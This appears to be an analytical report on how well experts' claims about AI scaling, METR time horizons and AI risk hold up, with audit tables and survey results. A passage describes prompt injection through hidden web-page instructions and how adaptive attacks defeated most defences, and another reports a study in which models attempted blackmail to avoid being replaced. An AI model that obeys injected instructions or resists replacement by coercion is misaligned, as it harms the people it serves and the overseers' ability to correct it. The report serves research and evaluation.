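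Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned smaller models, training them further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller scale than ordinary ones, and more examples lower that scale further. By extrapolating this trend back to zero examples, Snell and colleagues could predict the scale at which ordinary models would begin to succeed. In the best cases, they could do this for models with up to four times the computing power of the ones they had used. That is useful to a company about to train a slightly larger model, but it's a much smaller range than the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

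Berti and colleagues list other methods, including PassUntil, which generates answers until one is correct. It can detect success rates well under one in a thousand, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Hoffmann's formula covers only the first stage of training. Developers now also put a great deal of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computing power per question. N and D don't measure either kind of computation, so a forecast based only on them can miss large improvements.

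Performance also seems to rise in regular ways with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published graphs in which scores in a mathematics competition rose roughly with the logarithm of each. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs and successfully extrapolated one to 100,000 hours of processor time. But such curves level off, and the ceiling differed between training methods. A forecaster who has seen only the early part of a curve may badly misjudge its ceiling.

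More reinforcement learning has not always brought progress as fast as people expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might let models complete eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

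A more recent forecast was too cautious. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to estimate how difficult a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. Their median prediction was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the test tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes is above the level forecast for 2028.

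### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has people with relevant expertise do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve for each model:

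probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every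 attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

METR's January 2026 revision of its task collection gave these estimates, with wide confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
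| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything higher. METR therefore added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour week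 in one year would take about three doublings, or one every four months, which is roughly consistent with the reported rate.

The doubling time for AI time horizons depends on the period measured. METR's January revision gives 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart, which actually showed seven. Four months is close to the revised estimate from 2023 onwards. An auditor has to find out which period an expert had in mind before calling a stated doubling time wrong.

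### How uncertain are the horizons?

METR's March 2026 analysis estimated how much several sources of error could change the results for the best models of the time:

| Source of error | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to twice as high |
| Noise in human completion times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
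| Inclusion of publicly available tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 without them; most others change by 5 to 10% |

Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January's collection, people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the rest. Because people's times vary so much, METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that seem longest. Easy tasks can also distort the results, because occasional failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. When METR recalculated the results as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

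Most of METR's alternative methods lower the 50% horizon, but one outside check raised it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its completion times, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

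This stability matters more for extrapolation than the exact horizon does. If every horizon were 2.3 times too high, models would reach a given task length about 1.2 doublings later than the trend suggests. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of just over four months.

A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the quality of the whole result. Newsroom America reports that the November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

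*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from models' scores on a general index of ability, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The comparison is imperfect because METR didn't measure these horizons directly and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR's own results on messy tasks point in the same direction, so an expert should not cite METR's horizon as the length of a job that a company can hand over to AI.

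### What extrapolating the trend assumes

METR plots time horizons against release dates, so its trend is not a scaling law. The trend combines the effects of larger models, better methods, more reinforcement learning and more spending. Even if loss keeps following Hoffmann's formula exactly, the time horizon trend could slow if companies stop increasing their spending, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

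METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a particular date. METR had seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling, so it did not use an S-shaped curve. That is a reasonable way to describe past data, but a slowdown could still begin before 2030.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different horizons within a few years. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in late November 2026 and doubles every seven months, it would reach about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, by the end of 2030, about 49 months later. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Two experts could both write that "current trends will continue" and expect horizons that differ by a factor of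 about 100.

### Verdicts on four common statements

| Statement | Quantity, range and date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Scaling is predictable" | Loss in the first stage of training, using the same methods, for up to 10,000 times more computing power (shown in 2023) | Supported |
| | Scores on individual tasks in general (18 of 46 followed a simple curve in the 2025 analysis) | Contradicted |
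| "Abilities arrive without warning" | Abilities that smaller models lack, using any available method (predicted for some tasks over a fourfold range in 2024) | Contested |
| "Scaling has hit a wall" | Time horizon on checkable software tasks, up to about a working week (November 2026) | Contradicted |
| | Gains in leading models from the first stage of training alone | Not checkable with public data |
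| "Current trends will continue to 2030" | Time horizon on checkable software tasks from 2027 to 2030 | Not checkable yet |

If an expert writes only that scaling is predictable, an auditor cannot tell which of the first two verdicts applies. If the rest of the rationale is about investment in larger models, the expert probably means that loss is predictable. If it is about the arrival of dangerous abilities, the argument depends on task scores being predictable, and that claim has much weaker support.

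"Without warning" can also describe a capability that was forecast for the wrong date. The forecast included models eventually reaching 30 minutes without written reasoning, but the date was off by years. For a government preparing safeguards, that could be nearly as bad as having no forecast.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, so both "exponential growth" and "a wall" may reflect the choice of measure. He has a point about general ability, but testing a claim that progress has stopped doesn't require such a scale. If models now complete tasks that earlier ones could not, progress on those tasks has not stopped. Hoffmann's formula has always included diminishing returns in loss, so they don't amount to a wall.

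In the most direct assessment of a leading company from the inside, METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the published version. METR estimated that abilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR, the removed evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so this is weaker support than the time horizon results, which outsiders can partly recheck.

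Whether the trend can last until 2030 depends partly on electricity, chips and data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Under Hoffmann's formula, that increase would remove about three quarters of the loss above E, but the formula doesn't relate loss to hours of human work.

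One Delphi participant expected models to "reliably" finish software tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030, a forecast that no scaling law could confirm. If "reliably" means half the time, the best models had reached the lower end of that range by November 2026. If it means at least 80% of the time, the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

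## What does a check of published rationales show?

The forecast of 40-to-80-hour tasks comes from one of the 119 excerpts that Saeri and colleagues printed in a supplement to the Delphi study. The small audit below covers nine claims, including this one. Six come from that study and three from LEAP's first waves. Five of the nine support a high estimate of risk. The other four are reasons to expect less danger or slower progress, which LEAP's experts associate with lower risk.

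The experts wrote all nine rationales between June and November 2025. Each claim has one verdict based on the evidence available at that time and another based on the evidence available in December 2026. The verdicts only illustrate the method, because no second coder has repeated the work and most comments make it obvious which way their authors lean.

| Source and leaning | Claim, with the expert's words | Verdict when written | Verdict in December 2026 |
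|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, high risk | AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year" | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Delphi, high risk | "All prompts are processed identically", whether they come from an administrator or a user | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Delphi, high risk | Opaque AI has already killed people, as in "plane crashes due to the AI technology" | Contradicted | Contradicted |
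| Delphi, high risk | By 2030, there is "not a present solvable digital security challenge" that AI agents can't overcome alone | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Delphi, high risk | By 2030, models "reliably autonomously complete" software tasks of 40 to 80 hours | Not checkable | Supported for 40-hour tasks at 50% success; otherwise not checkable |
| Delphi, low risk | No AI tools are yet "so advanced that they can create their own goals" | Not checkable without a definition | Not checkable without a definition |
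| LEAP, slow progress | "We'll run out of decent training data" | Contested | Contested |
| LEAP, slow progress | "The limits of scaling may be soon reached" | Contested | Contradicted for AI progress as a whole; not checkable for the first stage of training |
| LEAP, slow progress | Current AI can't do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all" | Supported | Outdated |

### A threshold of $20 billion

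In the claim about scams, the expert had apparently divided the rubric's catastrophic threshold of $100 billion by the survey's five years. An auditor who compared the claim only with the $100 billion figure could mark it wrong, but other excerpts make the annual reading almost certain. A comment on misinformation gives $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, then expresses doubt that anyone could keep the losses "below $100B in 5 years". A comment on discrimination mentions $2 billion a year, which is a fifth of $10 billion, the top of the next level down.

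The rubric caused some of the problems. When Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold, they left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion that no level covers. If the levels refer to five-year totals, a harm costing between $2 billion and $20 billion a year fits no level. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses in the gap. An expert who expected $50 billion in losses had to pick a level that was either too low or too high.

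The remaining factual claim is that AI scams cost more than $20 billion a year. In autumn 2025, the FBI's latest count of losses from internet crime was $16.6 billion, for 2024. This included crimes that didn't involve AI, but only losses reported to one American agency. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, estimated from surveys in 42 countries that people had lost $442 billion to scams in a year. If that is right, the expert would be correct even if AI played a part in only 4.5% of the losses. But the Alliance's estimate a year earlier was over $1 trillion, and such a large change reflects the difficulty of measuring scams more than a change in criminal activity.

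The FBI's total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion, more than double the figure for 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That total would establish the expert's $20 billion claim by itself only if AI were involved in about 95% of the losses, so comparing the two figures isn't enough to mark the claim as supported. The claim may well be true worldwide, but there is no reliable estimate of AI's share. Producing one would require investigators to record whether the criminals in each case had used AI, and preferably whether they would have succeeded without it.

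The comment on misinformation also puts scam losses in Australia at around $10 billion a year. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from banks, police and the public, counted A$2.03 billion for 2024. Unrecorded losses would have to be about four times the recorded ones for the $10 billion figure to be right.

### Two claims that were wrong from the start

The expert's claim about prompts concerns a real weakness. A chatbot typically receives instructions from the company that runs it, questions from the user and text from documents or web pages, and the model reads all of this as a single sequence of tokens. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page and hope that the model obeys it. This is known as prompt injection. The expert called it an inherent flaw in the architecture and concluded that only external safeguards could help.

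Models don't have to treat all prompts identically, and external safeguards are not the only option. The token sequence contains markers that show who wrote each part, and developers train models to give some writers more authority than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which a user or a document tried to override instructions from someone with more authority. The model became up to 63% more robust, and it also resisted kinds of attack that were absent from its training. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev and colleagues changed the architecture so that the model represents instructions and other text differently from the first layer onwards. However, the same parameters still process every token, and nothing in the usual design guarantees that the administrator's instructions will win.

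The expert's practical conclusion, that safeguards were unlikely to prevent every attack, was still sound, and it has better support than the expert gave it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 while the Delphi study was still running, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. If an audit published only the word "contradicted", without explaining that it applied to the expert's premise, readers might think that these systems were secure.

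A panellist rating the lack of transparency in AI wrote that black-box systems had already caused deaths, and gave Boeing's crashes as an example. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor showed the nose pointing too high. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data.

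The Boeing crashes don't support the panellist's argument, even if any automatic control system counts as AI. The panellist argued that nobody can understand the reasoning inside a black box, but Boeing's engineers could read the rules in MCAS. The company itself failed to be transparent, because it left the program out of the pilots' manuals. The panellist also cited misdiagnoses in healthcare, without naming a case, so rejecting the Boeing example doesn't show that opaque AI is harmless.

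### Extrapolating from time horizons

Two of the Delphi claims extrapolate METR's time horizons to 2030. The expert who wrote about digital security began with the condition that current trends continue. At the time, METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours and the long-run doubling time at about seven months. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate for five more years, it would reach nearly 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

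That would be a remarkable ability, but the expert's conclusion covers every security challenge anyone can solve today. METR's horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and most of its tasks have no opponent who notices an attack and responds. A long horizon therefore makes the conclusion more plausible but doesn't establish it. The expert did allow that defenders with enough resources to keep up would have some chance. The forecast can't be checked until 2030, but an auditor can already say that the evidence is too narrow to support such a broad conclusion.

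The expert who forecast 40 to 80 hours called that range conservative. At a 50% success rate, the lower end has already proved so, because the best models reached it about four years early. This forecast is the best-supported part of the rationale and the easiest to check, but to argue that capable models would lead to catastrophe, the expert also expected a misaligned system to go undetected. The expert cited "compelling empirical and theoretical reasons" for this but named none, so an auditor cannot check the part of the rationale that matters most for the probability of catastrophe.

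LEAP's organisers, Murphy and colleagues, added footnotes to some of the rationales they quote, comparing the expert's statement with the record. One expert wrote that scores on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months. The footnote gives a rise from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, which is closer to 4 points every two months. Another expert inferred from METR's results that time horizons grow 4 to 10 times longer every year. Murphy and colleagues thought this was probably right but uncertain. A seven-month doubling time gives growth of only 3.3 times a year, just below the expert's range, and a four-month doubling time gives 8. These notes take only a line or two each and are more useful to readers than another quotation would be.

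### Reasons for expecting less

The panellist who doubted that AI tools could create their own goals added that private laboratories might have such systems. Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as a goal. If subtasks count, the claim was already false when the panellist wrote it, because AI agents routinely set their own subtasks. The evidence from 2025 is harder to interpret if a goal has to be an aim that nobody gave the system.

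Another Delphi panellist cited Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) as proof that recent models lie, and even threaten people, to pursue their goals. Researchers placed 16 models in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had given the models a goal in that version, but some models also tried blackmail when their only apparent motive was to avoid replacement. This looks like an aim that nobody assigned, though it could also be imitation of the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Anthropic also stressed that the situations were artificial. The panellist described the result accurately but omitted this caveat.

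Whether AI has goals of its own hardly matters for the survey. The risk being rated is titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but its definition includes misaligned behaviour that people introduce by accident during design and development. That covers a system with no goals of its own that causes harm because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. So even if the panellist who denied that AI has its own goals is right, that doesn't justify a low rating. Nor does the other panellist's argument, which blamed human values imprinted into the model. Both seem to have responded to the title rather than the definition.

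The expert never asserted the claim about training data. Murphy and colleagues quote a respondent who felt torn between two stories about AI. In one, its potential is overhyped and developers will run out of decent data. In the other, people are deluded in thinking that intelligence is unique to humans. An auditor who extracted only the first story would attribute to the expert a belief they held at most half-heartedly. The verdict in the table therefore applies to the claim, not the expert.

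The best-known estimate supports part of the claim. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By spring 2025, Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate, so a training set that doubled three more times would use nearly all of the estimated stock.

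But these dates have moved before. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the same group expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later revised that estimate, partly because developers had learned to get more out of ordinary web pages and to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, although the benefit disappears with many more repetitions. Developers can also generate data with other models, or use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs far less human writing.

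The claim that training text will run out is therefore separate from the claim that progress will stall. LEAP's respondents disagreed about whether progress would slow. One wrote that the scarcity of human-written mathematics was a key bottleneck and that performance would improve slowly until models had better proofs to learn from. Another expected laboratories to have enormous amounts of mathematical data by 2031 if they thought it worthwhile, and expected reinforcement learning to solve the problem. The advances in mathematics since then fit the second respondent's forecast better. They don't show how much unused text is left, which outsiders can't determine because leading developers no longer publish what they train on.

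The expert who thought the limits of scaling were near was forecasting electricity use, and hedged the claim with "indications" and "may". The Information had reported one such indication in November 2024, when it wrote that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. But models trained to reason at length were advancing quickly, and have continued to. Even if the claim were right, it would be a weak reason for a low electricity forecast, because a company that gains little from larger training runs may use the power for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or serving more customers.

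The claim about creative mathematics is the clearest case of a good reason that went out of date. LEAP's second wave asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. The evidence at the time fitted this well. The best models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but other respondents pointed out that the models were solving fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

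The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved using AI in November 2026. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to how companies were pursuing this.

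The mathematician was right about "the current generation of AI", but anyone who repeats the sentence in December 2026 is describing a different generation. A mathematician in the first wave made a riskier claim, doubting that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, and was proved wrong within 18 months.

Some low forecasts for the same question were based on the timing of the prize rather than on doubts about AI's creativity. The prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published. If the question depends on the award, the new proof can't count before late 2028. People who forecast "no" for 2027 would then be correct, including those whose only reason was that AI lacked the necessary creativity.

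### Few experts mention sudden emergence

The claim that dangerous abilities emerge from scaling appears in the main text of the Delphi paper but in none of the 119 excerpts in the supplement. One excerpt lists "continued capability scaling" among the causes of risk, without suggesting that abilities arrive suddenly. A few others use "emergent" to describe the behaviour of many AI agents interacting, or "emergence" to mean only that a capability has appeared.

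Saeri and colleagues published five points under dangerous capabilities, favouring those that several experts had made. The five covered the automation of cyberattacks, the spread of capabilities beyond anyone's control, drones in Ukraine, biology models, and the pace of development compared with that of governance. If sudden emergence had been a common argument, it would probably have been included. But five points are not many, and the full set of comments in the study's open data may well contain more about emergence.

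Experts in LEAP often discussed scale. Those who expected rapid progress cited a "steep scaling curve" and METR's trend, while those who expected slow progress wrote that language models would need a "massive paradigm shift", or that scaling would bring diminishing returns. In the published analyses of the first two waves, the closest any expert came to mentioning sudden emergence was a remark that electricity use would not grow exceptionally fast unless scaling led to "qualitative leaps". On this evidence, experts' written reasons address whether progress will continue much more often than whether it comes in jumps.

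### Why the table gives no error rate

Evidence already contradicted two of the nine claims (22%) when the experts wrote them, but these nine can't establish how often experts are wrong. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%, and they are far from random. Saeri and colleagues chose excerpts that were concrete and clear, and Murphy and colleagues chose quotations to illustrate high and low forecasts. The nine were picked from those selections because each raises a different problem for an auditor. A different choice of nine could also easily reverse the pattern in the table, where both contradicted claims point towards high risk and the claims that events overtook point towards slow progress.

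Readers can't tell how many people wrote the excerpts, because the supplement omits identifiers to protect the experts' anonymity. Five of the 119 excerpts repeat another word for word, since the same comment appears under two or three risks. The $20 billion threshold appears in four excerpts, on discrimination, misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. The unusual conversion and similar style suggest that one person wrote all four, so they may not show agreement between experts.

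To estimate an error rate, auditors would have to draw comments at random from everything the panel wrote, count each person once, and report how many comments contained anything checkable. That number could be small, since four of the nine claims here were not checkable when the experts wrote them, even though all nine were picked with checking in mind.

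## How often are experts' beliefs about AI out of date?

The Delphi panellist who wrote that models process all prompts identically had missed published research that showed otherwise. More reading would have helped the panellist, but not the LEAP mathematician who claimed that AI couldn't do creative mathematics, because the results that contradicted that claim came out later.

No large survey about AI risk seems to have quizzed a random sample of experts on published findings, which would show how often they miss existing results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular ideas. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most other comparisons test experts' forecasts, so they measure foresight more than knowledge of existing results.

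### What AI researchers know about safety research

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the two lowest points, "never heard of it" or "heard of it":

| Concept | Subject | Little or no familiarity |
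|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |
| The AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% |

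Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

The paper's abstract gives a different figure for instrumental convergence, stating that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it. Quoting that figure understates what the experts knew, because the 21% are those who chose one of the two highest points on the scale, for knowing the concept well or knowing a fair amount about it. Another 63% chose one of the two lowest points, and the remaining 16% knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the concept, and the true share is higher, perhaps much higher,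 because the 63% includes those who answered "heard of it".

Experts can know an idea without knowing its name. Many of the 43% who barely recognised the term "empirical risk minimization" probably apply it at work, since it means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. Similarly, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea.

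Respondents also rated nine statements about AI. Field based these on the main objections that a language model extracted from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers. The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a badly behaved system. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These were only tendencies, since 43% of all respondents agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

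The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety, but the connection was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The connection looks stronger in one other comparison, but the better-informed group was small. Of the 20 to 25 respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, only 15% (three or four people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

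Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to read about the danger. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments, because the reading took just a few minutes and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

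Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the worried respondents were right, because instrumental convergence is a theoretical prediction that someone can understand and still reject. To measure outdated beliefs, a survey would have to ask what a particular experiment found, so that answers could be checked against the result.

The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less than the other respondents about empirical machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields. But there were at most ten of them, mostly from a single Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the study. Their average ratings of the nine statements are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7 rounded, for example), so apparently only seven answered that part. In a group this small, replacing two or three people could have changed the result.

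### Virologists and language models

In biosecurity, experts gave dates that researchers could check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 highly accurate generalist forecasters. Most participants thought it would be after 2030 before AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025.

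The institute says both that experts underestimated "current" abilities and that models reached those abilities in the months after the survey. If the second description is right, the participants could not have looked up the o3 result, and they failed to foresee it. But the result was only months away, and their forecasts were at least five years too late. People who knew how well existing models performed would probably not have expected such a long wait, so the participants probably also lacked some knowledge of the state of the technology.

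The mistake should have affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. Taken literally, these answers imply that the o3 result should have multiplied the median estimate by five.

A later survey casts doubt on whether it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of a very similar outbreak in 2028. By then o3 had passed the test, but the median forecast was still 0.3%. The two panels may have had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. Perhaps some respondents hadn't heard about o3, and others had but no longer thought the test was a good measure of danger.

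Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a randomised trial in which novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use the language models of summer 2025. This time the forecasters expected too much of AI:

| Share completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
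| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 153 participants, about five succeeded without language models and about four with them. Those numbers are too small to show whether the models helped slightly, but they do show that 27% was much too high. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

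The models already existed when this forecast was made, but nobody had yet measured how much they helped novices. The error therefore didn't come from overlooking published evidence or failing to foresee better AI. An auditor at the time would have had to call the forecast not checkable, but could now call it contradicted for those models.

In the two biosecurity studies, experts underestimated how well models would answer written questions but overestimated how much models would help with laboratory work, so experts do not always underestimate AI. The second error would tend to make the risk look larger. After 65 of the respondents learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

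### The 2022 tournament

The largest errors about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were underestimates of its progress. Besides the three language-model benchmarks, participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-level performance by July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%.

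Anyone who underestimated the general progress of language models would have been wrong on all four outcomes, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have made all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities did.

Some of that mistake was avoidable. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review, examines earlier forecasts for two of the same benchmarks. By mid-2022, scores had already reached the far upper end of what the forecasters thought plausible. Experts' informal predictions had also been too low, according to the review. The tournament took place in 2022 too, so at least some participants could have learned that forecasts for these benchmarks had just proved too cautious.

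The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air:

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

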